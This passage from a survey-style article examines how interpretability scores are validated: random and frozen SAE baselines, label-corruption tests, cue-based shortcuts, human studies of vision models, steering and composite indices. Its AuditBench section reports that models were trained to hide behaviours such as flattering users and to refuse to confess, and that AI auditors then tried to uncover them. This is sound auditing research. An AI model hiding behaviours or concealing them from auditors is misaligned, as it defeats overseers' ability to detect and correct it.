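- frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values
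- frozen encoder: random weights determine what each feature responds to, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder
- soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but their cosine similarity to their random starting values must stay at or above 0.8

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 on identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL test of changing one fact without changing others). These figures are for whichever restricted SAE did best on each test. The table gives separate results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2b, averaged over three seeds. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations, and 1 is perfect.

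| | Explained variance | Concept from one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

A useless SAE would score about 0.5 on both tests. Guessing gives 0.5 on the concept test. The causal editing score averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would also get about 0.5. In a run on another model, an SAE that failed to reconstruct anything scored 0.485. The frozen decoder keeps 87 percent of the fully trained SAE's advantage over 0.5 on the concept test, but only 25 percent on causal editing. The causal editing test therefore does detect that the frozen decoder's directions are random.

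A soft-frozen feature can learn a lot, even though it is very unlikely to match a given target exactly. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting value to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.3, the SAE still scored 0.681 on causal editing and 0.637 on the concept test.

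Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than random dictionaries in 21 of the 30 comparisons on the concept test and 20 of the 30 on causal editing. Random dictionaries therefore come close to trained ones more often than they equal them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the concept test is easy to pass because, among a dictionary's 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

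Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. They present all this as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of SAEs.

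### Corrupting the labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests the formulas that compare a unit's activity with a concept. Suppose a unit is active on pictures of pets, and the test set contains two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common score is the share of the active pictures that fit the explanation. It gives a perfect 1 to both "pet" and "animal", although "animal" is too broad. Another score is the share of pictures fitting the explanation that activate the unit. It gives 1 to "pet" and also to "dog", which is too narrow. Intersection over union, the measure used in Network Dissection, gives 1 only to "pet", with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

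Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. One deleted a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The other doubled the number of labels by adding random false ones, which makes it too broad. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for over 90 percent of units in both tests, on real networks as well as simulated units. Only five of 18 scores passed: intersection over union, F1 (a similar measure of overlap), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

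Balanced accuracy, which researchers often use for detection and fuzzing, fell for only 54 percent of real units when the labels doubled, because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of 100,000 pictures, and the unit is active on exactly those. Adding 100 false labels turns 100 of the 99,900 inactive pictures into errors, which lowers balanced accuracy from 1 to 0.9995 and intersection over union from 1 to 0.5.

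The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. Pearson correlation passed both tests on a random sample, but it failed the test with extra labels when half the examples were ones that strongly activate the unit. Bills and colleagues used a similar mix for their simulation scores. Such a sample has few ordinary examples that could show an explanation is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each score ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones for units whose function is known. Correlation did best, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.66 with the mixed sample.

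They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient. A formula that detects bad labels can still score trained and random networks similarly, as it would if the features of both matched their labels.

### Withholding the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well one could do on these tests without seeing the explanation. Most of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of SAE features and their scores. In each of its fuzzing tests, a language model judges whether the marked tokens in 25 excerpts fit an explanation. In 20 of the excerpts, the marks show where the feature is active. In the other five, the feature is inactive, and software chooses which tokens to mark.

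The software marks too many tokens in the inactive excerpts. It bases the number of marks there on how many tokens activate the feature in the active excerpts, but in the active excerpts it marks only tokens with at least 30 percent of the maximum activation. For features of GPT-2 small, inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that answers "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from the number in the inactive excerpts. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.838.

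This rule has an unfair advantage because Chen told it how many marks the inactive excerpts had. A rule that had to infer this from the marks in each test scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Another looked at one excerpt at a time and answered "yes" if the marked tokens were all next to each other. It scored 0.913 on the new features, but on a small set of tests for Gemma it did worse than the language models, at 0.730 against 0.794. (Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.)

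Simulation scores have a similar weakness. On Neuronpedia, the software centres active excerpts on their strongest activation, so 91 percent of the active excerpts for the 500 features have that activation on the middle token. Predicting activity only on the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.

These results show that a high score is possible without the explanation, but they don't show that the language models earned their scores that way. Chen checked this by giving active and inactive excerpts the same distribution of marks. The counting rule fell to chance, at 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the language models, changed by only 0.001. A published difference of 0.03 between two dictionaries also barely changed when Llama rescored them without the cues. Chen therefore does not conclude that published rankings are wrong. A separate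 test found no evidence that centring the excerpts had changed the ranking of 49 features, but the test was weak because it also missed a centring cue that Chen had planted.

Chen then cut new excerpts at random positions, so that the middle token was no longer special, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate the 49 features. Its predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled among features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Without the cues, both models' scores depended almost entirely on the explanations, as they should in a test of explanations. They were also much lower than the 0.732 that the middle-token rule achieved on the original excerpts.

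Tools that describe a model's activations in words, such as activation oracles, need a similar control. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested whether the describing model could answer the same questions from the original input text alone. For some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing, so high accuracy on those tasks is not evidence that the tool gets information from the activations.

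### Readable features in random networks

The scores for random transformers could still be correct, because random networks can preserve real structure in their inputs. Text is sparse, meaning that any given word or topic is absent from most sentences. Suppose an input vector is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and the columns of D are their directions. A layer with random weights W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an SAE may still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks with such steps seemed to preserve this sparse structure and could even make their outputs sparser than their inputs.

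The noise version supports this reply. When the same word no longer had the same vector each time, the structure was gone and the scores fell to chance, so the scores do measure something about the activations. In chess, by contrast, a concept such as a fork (a piece attacking two others at once) depends on how several pieces are arranged and is not written into the input the way a word is. Other researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

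If this is right, an automated interpretability score can be valid evidence that people can tell from a feature's description when the feature will be active. It isn't enough by itself to show that they understand what the model has learned, because a model that has learned nothing can score about as well. Anyone deciding whether to trust a medical chatbot needs that understanding, since they can already read a patient's question and the difficulty is in knowing what the model does with it.

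Trained models may still have readable features that random ones lack, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude otherwise. Features in the later layers of a trained model are less tied to single words, so explaining them equally well may be a greater achievement. Subtracting the random model's score from the trained model's would miss this, and a difference of zero would not mean that nobody understands the trained model.

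### Matching features to labelled concepts

Some newer measures pass at least some of these controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, June 2026) proposes two such measures for SAEs trained on image models. Both need pictures in which people have already labelled the concepts, such as a bird's bill shape or the objects in a street scene.

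MATCHScore measures how well features match the labels. For each concept, a search procedure picks up to three features that together are active on the right pictures, and the score is the average F1 over all concepts. TAPAScore then tests whether the matched features respond when the concept itself changes. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The score is:

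TAPAScore = Δ(added) − Δ(removed)

Each Δ is the share of pairs in which the matched features switch on, minus the share in which they switch off. Suppose that in 100 pairs the features for "striped" switch on 60 times and off 5 times, and those for "plain" switch on 10 times and off 50 times. The score is then 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a maximum of 2.

Both measures fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random feature activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Three existing measures did not fall reliably. One of them, which checks whether an SAE keeps similar images close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. However, MATCHScore rises with dictionary size even in untrained SAEs, because a larger dictionary produces more matches by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of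 an untrained SAE of the same size.

The two measures can disagree. For one SAE design tested on birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably when the concept changed. For example, a feature may match "sports ball" because it responds to tennis scenes, so removing the ball would have little effect on it.

An untrained SAE is an easier control to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' restricted SAEs, which learn everything except the frozen part. Klotz and colleagues also used only trained image models, so their results do not show whether the measures would distinguish a trained image model from a random one.

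A larger limitation is that both scores need labels. As with Network Dissection, a feature that matches no labelled concept cannot raise either score, and both scores depend on the quality of the labels. In the bird pictures, some labels for striped breasts were wrong, and purple underparts were so rare that the SAE never learned a feature for them. For language models, someone would first have to decide which concepts to label.

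### Reporting the best uninformed baseline

Researchers should report every score beside its best uninformed baseline, which is the highest score achievable on the same test without the property the score is meant to measure. The right baseline depends on the claim the score is used to support.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The explanation predicts when the feature is active | The best rule that ignores the explanation, and the same scorer with shuffled explanations |
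| Training the SAE found these features | SAEs with a frozen encoder or decoder |
| The features reflect what the model learned | The same procedure on a randomized model |
| A description draws on the model's activations | The same describing model with only the input text |

Chen turns the first row into a formal condition. A score is evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats every rule in a stated set that ignores the explanation, and fails to do so when given a shuffled explanation. A guessing baseline of 0.5 would be too low here, because 0.838 would look strong even though counting marks scores 0.969 on the same test. Tests with human participants also need baselines, starting with the accuracy expected from guessing.

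A single randomized model may score unusually high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, proposes running the procedure on many randomized models and calculating a p-value:

p = (1 + number of randomized models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomized models)

If none of 19 randomized models scores as high as the real one, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Korznikov and colleagues needed roughly 12 GPU-hours to train each SAE, so training 19 would take about 228 GPU-hours for one layer of a small model. A low p-value shows only that the real model scores higher than random ones would, possibly by very little, so readers also need the baseline score. A regulator with a licensing threshold of 0.70 should want to know whether a randomized copy of the same model would score 0.50 or 0.69.

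## Whether different measures agree and predict anything useful

The best evidence that one number can summarize a model's interpretability comes from computer vision. Most people can easily recognize what a photograph shows, so researchers can test how well people understand a vision model's features without training the participants first. If people who do well on one such test of a model also do well on a very different test of the same model, that is convergent evidence for a single score.

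### Choosing between two images

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image-recognition models. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of the model and nine that activate it least, then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more. The researchers randomly chose 84 units from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. The score was the share of correct answers, with 50 percent expected from guessing.

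When the examples were real photographs, all nine models scored about 80 percent, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The scores also depended on an easy version of the task, in which the two new images were the most and least activating in the collection. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply, and units that people understood well in the easy version were not always understandable in the harder one.

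Such experiments are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with software that judges how similar two images look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new image q and a set of examples E. The software calculates how much better each new image fits the strongly activating examples E⁺ than the weakly activating ones E⁻, and converts the difference into a probability of choosing correctly:

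Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the correct image, q⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The constant α sets how confident the software is and is the only quantity the researchers fitted to human answers. If Δ is 0.3 for the correct image and −0.1 for the other, the difference is 0.4, and with an α of 5 the probability p is 0.88. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

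The automated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human answers would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82 across units. The researchers then used the software to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models, and 236 new participants found the first group much easier. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers made the prediction before they had the human data.

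However, the human and software results came from the same test with the same kinds of images. Their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity on Campbell and Fiske's scale, and a flaw in the test could affect both sets of results.

### A baseline that differs between models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found such a flaw. Participants can sometimes answer by elimination. If the weakly activating examples include corn and one of the new images shows corn, a participant can reject that image without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry little information about it. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored higher, by different amounts for the two models.

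| Model | Original score | Uninformed baseline | Points above baseline | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23.0 | 57.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26.4 | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 has a higher original score than ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking, as Colin and colleagues point out. But ResNet-50 could rise at most 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could rise 46.4. As a share of the possible gain, the two are practically tied, so the test gives no good reason to call either model more interpretable. The automated version also compares new images with the weakly activating examples, so it may have the same problem.

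### Pointing and naming

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by elimination and used them on six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from images with category labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text.

The researchers trained an SAE on each model's final representation, then ran the same 559 images through every model and selected the three features that mattered most to its classification of each image. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. Participants learned about each feature from a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine real images that also do, and heatmaps showing where in those images it is active. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants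 who passed the quality checks.

In the pointing task, participants clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the image's pixels with lower activation than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average activation. The score is:

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a spot with average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores 1. If a feature is active in one small area, m might be 0.8, and a click at p = 0.9 would score 0.75. If the feature is more spread out, with m = 0.5, the same click would score 0.9.

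Someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m on this score, although Colin and colleagues describe it as anchored to chance. That average is 0.5 when m is 0.5, but 0.35 when m is 0.8. Participants who knew nothing about the feature would probably not click at random, because many would choose the most prominent object. The study did not include a control group that clicked without seeing the examples, so it did not measure how uninformed participants would score.

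In the naming task, participants described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Plausibility is how well the description matches the image regions where the feature is most active, scored with CLIP. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, scored with a language model that compares sentences. The table gives each model's median for every measure except confidence, which is an average.

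| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 0.803 | 0.860 | 0.710 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.714 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models, which are about the same size, on every measure except confidence. Across the six models, pointing correlated with plausibility at 0.84 (p = 0.036) and with agreement at 0.82 (p = 0.046). Plausibility and agreement correlated at 0.80 (p = 0.059). Pointing at part of an image and writing a sentence are very different tasks with very different scoring rules, so the testing method alone is unlikely to explain these correlations. Colin and colleagues conclude that they are measuring a stable property of the models' representations.

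People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A score based on whether users felt they understood a model could have ranked DINOv2 first.

### How much six models can show

The correlation of 0.84 between pointing and plausibility is very imprecise because it comes from only six models. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be almost zero or nearly perfect.

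Much of the agreement among the measures also comes from the gap between the two older models and the four foundation models. Recalculating from the published medians for the foundation models alone, pointing correlates at about 0.75 with plausibility and 0.61 with agreement, while plausibility and agreement are essentially uncorrelated (−0.04). Four models are far too few to show that the measures disagree. But the study also provides little evidence that they agree within such a group, which is what a buyer choosing among current models needs to know.

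Both tasks also use the same SAEs, example images and heatmaps, so a poor SAE could lower all three scores. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and found that between 50 and 84 percent of the original features had a close match in it. Restricting the pointing scores to those features left the ranking unchanged, except that CLIP and DINOv3, which had been almost tied, swapped places. The heatmap method mattered more. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell from second to fourth.

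Even if the measures agree perfectly, they cover only single features in the final representation, and not how the model produces or combines them.

### Interpretability and capability

A useful interpretability score should measure something other than capability. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures and performance on three vision benchmarks, and concluded that interpretability and capability are largely independent. However, the estimated correlations were not close to zero on two of the benchmarks. For classification accuracy, the rank correlation was −0.48 with pointing and −0.60 with plausibility. For dividing a scene into labelled regions, it was −0.54 and −0.77. With six models, even correlations this large can fail to reach significance.

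A much larger sample suggests that the relationship is negative. Zimmermann and colleagues ran their automated test on more than 70 million units from 835 vision models and found a correlation of −0.54 between a model's average score and its classification accuracy. This is compatible with Colin and colleagues' estimates, although the automated test may have the elimination flaw. Squaring −0.54 gives 0.29, so about 70 percent of the variance in the interpretability scores is unrelated to accuracy, and the score is not simply an inverse measure of capability.

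Changes in the score during training are harder to interpret. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its score started above chance before any training, rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, and then declined while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns to detect simple features such as colours, then replaces these detectors with ones for more complex features that people find harder to recognize. If so, the decline correctly reflects that single units have become harder to understand, but the network has also learned more that is worth understanding.

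The studies also differ on what makes a feature interpretable. Among Colin and colleagues' six models, those whose features were active in smaller, more confined regions tended to score better, with rank correlations of 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The 2023 experiment found no reliable relationship between how localized a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. Both could be right, because the newer result compares averages for whole models and uses SAE features, while the older one compares single units. But they have different implications for a developer trying to make a model more interpretable.

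### Measures that disagree

Several other comparisons have found much less agreement. In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared three methods for highlighting the pixels that matter to a model's prediction of whether a face is happy or angry. They asked 62 people and the model to identify the emotion from only the pixels each method ranked highest, starting with 5 percent of the image and ending with 60 percent.

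People consistently did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient, the simplest method. No method was clearly best for the model, and at some levels it did best with the plain gradient. The paper's title calls the two kinds of measure uncorrelated, but Biessmann and Refiano compare rankings and do not report a correlation coefficient, which would mean little with only three methods.

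The two measures might differ because the model's accuracy on partly hidden images tests whether a method found the pixels the model needs, while people's accuracy tests whether those pixels look to them like a happy or angry face. A method that always traced the outline of the mouth would help people even if the model relied on something else. The disagreement may therefore be another case of the difference between faithfulness and readability, and averaging the two measures would hide the disagreement.

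Disagreement also appears when only the explanation changes. In the 2023 experiment, participants saw either photographs or synthetic images that strongly activate a unit. For a few models, the units people understood well from photographs tended to be the ones they understood well from synthetic images, but this did not hold in general. The SAE metrics that Chanin compared also agreed only weakly on similar SAEs. Unlike the disagreement in the results for faces, this could largely be noise, because many of the metrics were unreliable.

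### Predicting how well features steer a model

Two measures can agree closely and still be useless, so it also matters whether they predict practical outcomes (criterion evidence). One practical use of a feature is steering, which means amplifying the feature to push a language model's text towards a concept as it writes. If a language model can easily explain when an SAE's features are active, one might expect those features to be good for steering too.

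*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested whether more interpretable sparse autoencoders are also more useful for steering, using 90 autoencoders for three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a 0 on any of them gives a score of 0.

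Kendall's τ between the automated interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval of 0.159 to 0.419. This is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better at steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The interpretability score therefore helps predict steering, but someone who used it to choose the better of two SAEs for steering would be wrong about a third of the time.

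Sparsity may explain part of the association by affecting both scores. τ was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, although the latter is compatible with no relationship. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.36.

The paper also reports that the association disappears for features that steer well. The researchers selected features whose amplification most changed the model's confidence about the next token, which raised average steering scores from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation (τ) between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection was −0.069. But an SAE can improve by a larger percentage and still steer worse. One that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200 percent, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by 100 percent but ends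 with the higher score. The result shows that interpretability does not predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection, but it does not show whether interpretability predicts how well the selected features steer.

Even after selection, the steering scores were low relative to the maximum of 2. Steering may be a poor criterion for these SAEs, or the scoring may be too noisy to reveal a stronger relationship. The study also compares only SAEs, so it cannot show whether a more interpretable language model is easier to steer.

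### Predicting whether auditors find faults

Finding a model's faults is a more important use of interpretability. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much an explanation helps by subtracting the success rate without it:

debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

One can make the same subtraction for finding faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. They taught half of the models with example conversations and half with invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the other half.

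An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the table shows some of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues added. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct.

| Added tool | Success rate | Change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
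| None | 35.5% | |
| A helper model writes many passages for the target to continue | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| A helper model writes many conversations, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| A helper model writes the start of many answers for the target to finish | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The three best tools do not examine the model's internals. Tools that do were helpful with some models. For models taught from documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. For models taught from conversations, the rate was about 34 percent with or without them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave little benefit on any group of models.

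Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools on their own, by checking whether each tool's output contained useful evidence about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the auditor. Sometimes the auditor rarely used the tool, sometimes it could not tell useful evidence from noise, and sometimes it saw the evidence but did not reach the right conclusion. Automated interpretability scoring likewise tests explanations on their own, and predicting when a feature is active is easier than using thousands of explanations to work out what is wrong with a model.

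A better auditor might close some of this gap, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model and human specialists may use internal tools differently. The type of internal tool could also matter. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares the individual neurons of altered models with those of the originals and reports that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The method needs no SAE, so a score based on SAE features could miss part of what makes a model easy to audit.

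Fault-finding is also harder to use as a criterion because tools that use only the model's output can succeed at it. An auditor may find a fault by prompting the model thousands of times without learning why the model behaves that way, so a model could be easy to audit but hard to understand. To test an interpretability score, researchers should measure how much explanations or internal tools add to the success rate, as Barez and colleagues' formula does, and not only the rate itself. None of these auditing studies tests whether models with higher interpretability scores are easier to audit.

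Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved their interpretability research towards practical uses of this kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to fully understand how neural networks work. Over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved. Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

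Lindsey gives a reason AuditBench's ranking of tools may not last. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Tools for examining a model's internals would then become more valuable, even if their performance stayed the same. An interpretability score that predicts how much such tools help on today's models would need new criterion evidence for later models.

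### A multitrait-multimethod study

Campbell and Fiske's method could show whether one score is enough. Researchers would measure three supposed aspects of interpretability in the same set of language models, once with human judges and once with language models as judges. They would also measure capability, to check that the interpretability scores don't just duplicate it.

| | With people | With language models |
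|---|---|---|
| Explaining features | People write explanations, and others use them to predict when features are active | Automated interpretability score |
| Predicting behaviour | People use explanations to predict the model's answers | A language model makes the same predictions |
| Finding planted faults | Human auditors use internal tools | An AI auditor uses internal tools |
| Capability | People grade the model's work | A language model grades it |

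For predicting a model's answers or finding its faults, the score would be the improvement over doing the same task without explanations or internal tools. Otherwise, a model with very predictable answers would look interpretable even if the explanations were worthless.

The eight measures give 28 pairwise correlations. The next table shows invented values for three possible results. In the first, interpretability is one property; in the second, its aspects are separate; and in the third, the scores depend mostly on who does the judging.

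| Correlation between | One property | Separate aspects | Mostly the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same aspect, with different judges | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Different aspects, with different judges | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Different aspects, with the same judge | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Capability and an aspect, with the same judge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Correlations are most informative when the measures test different aspects of interpretability, using different tasks and different judges. If these correlations are high, and correlations with capability are low, a single score loses little. The vision studies mainly provide other kinds of evidence. The correlation of 0.98 between people and software is for the same task, and Colin and colleagues' correlations are between different tasks that all used human participants.

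Unreliable measures would make the correlations too low. If two measures have reliabilities R₁ and R₂ and independent errors, the expected correlation between them is approximately:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.80, a perfect relationship between them would appear as a correlation of about 0.57. Researchers would therefore have to measure each reliability before concluding that two aspects are separate. Colin and colleagues' pilot suggests how to improve reliability on a limited budget. Testing 30 features thoroughly gave a more stable score for a model than testing 80 features with three trials on a single image each, and testing 60 features gave a more stable score still.

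The number of models matters at least as much. The 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.70 runs from −0.26 to 0.96 with six models, from 0.37 to 0.87 with 20, and from 0.50 to 0.83 with 40. As in a generalizability study, most of the models should be close competitors. The researchers would also have to plant the same faults in every model using several training methods, because the training method strongly affects how easy a fault is to find.

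Finally, researchers should check whether the score adds anything to what a buyer already knows. Suppose a model's size and release date predict auditors' success with a correlation of 0.60, and adding the interpretability score raises this to 0.61. The score might measure something real, but a buyer could predict which model is easier to audit almost as well without it.

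## How several measures are combined into one index

If interpretability turns out to have several separate aspects, summarizing it in one number requires a composite index, which is made by scaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Statisticians have decades of experience with such indices. They are used to rank countries and universities, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks AI companies.

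The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Of the ten steps in its checklist, the ones that most affect an interpretability score are the framework, the selection of indicators, scaling, weighting, aggregation and sensitivity analysis.

### From a definition to comparable numbers

The framework defines what the index measures and divides it into parts. The OECD advises designers to start from what they want to measure, not from the data they have. Building an index around automated interpretability scores because they are easy to produce would go against this advice. Since a composite index is usually formative, its designers have to use the framework to justify each indicator and can't rely on correlations.

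A common mistake in selecting indicators is to mix inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products counts effort as well as results. An interpretability index would make the same mistake if it added the number of sparse autoencoders a company has trained to a measure of how well people understand its model.

Some indicators will be missing for some models, for instance because a company won't give testers access to activations. Filling these gaps with the average of the other models is risky, because companies that expect a poor score may be the most likely to refuse access.

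The indicators then need a common scale. One popular method uses the lowest and highest values:

scaled value = (x − min) / (max − min)

Three hypothetical models show how much the choice of how to combine measures can matter. Each is scored on the readability, faithfulness and coverage of its explanations, where coverage is the share of the model's behaviour that has an explanation.

| | Readability | Faithfulness | Coverage |
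|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Each model has the lowest value on one indicator. If the designers rescaled the indicators using the minimum and maximum from these three models, each model would get a zero on its lowest indicator, and any formula that multiplies the indicators would give all three a total of zero.

Fixed limits avoid this. For example, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) calculates the Human Development Index (HDI) from countries' health, education and income, and its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the limits for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years. Fixed limits also prevent a new entrant from changing the others' scores, which happened with Margot and Luta's simplicity measure. The scores in the table already have fixed limits of 0 and 1, so the calculations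 below use them unchanged.

### How strength on one indicator pays for weakness on another

Most indices use a weighted arithmetic mean, and some use a geometric mean. With weights that add up to 1, the formulas are:

arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

The choice of formula and weights can put any of the three models first.

| Formula and weights | A | B | C | Ranked first |
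|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 0.633 | 0.600 | 0.617 | A |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 0.433 | 0.600 | 0.565 | B |
| Arithmetic mean, weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.67 | C |

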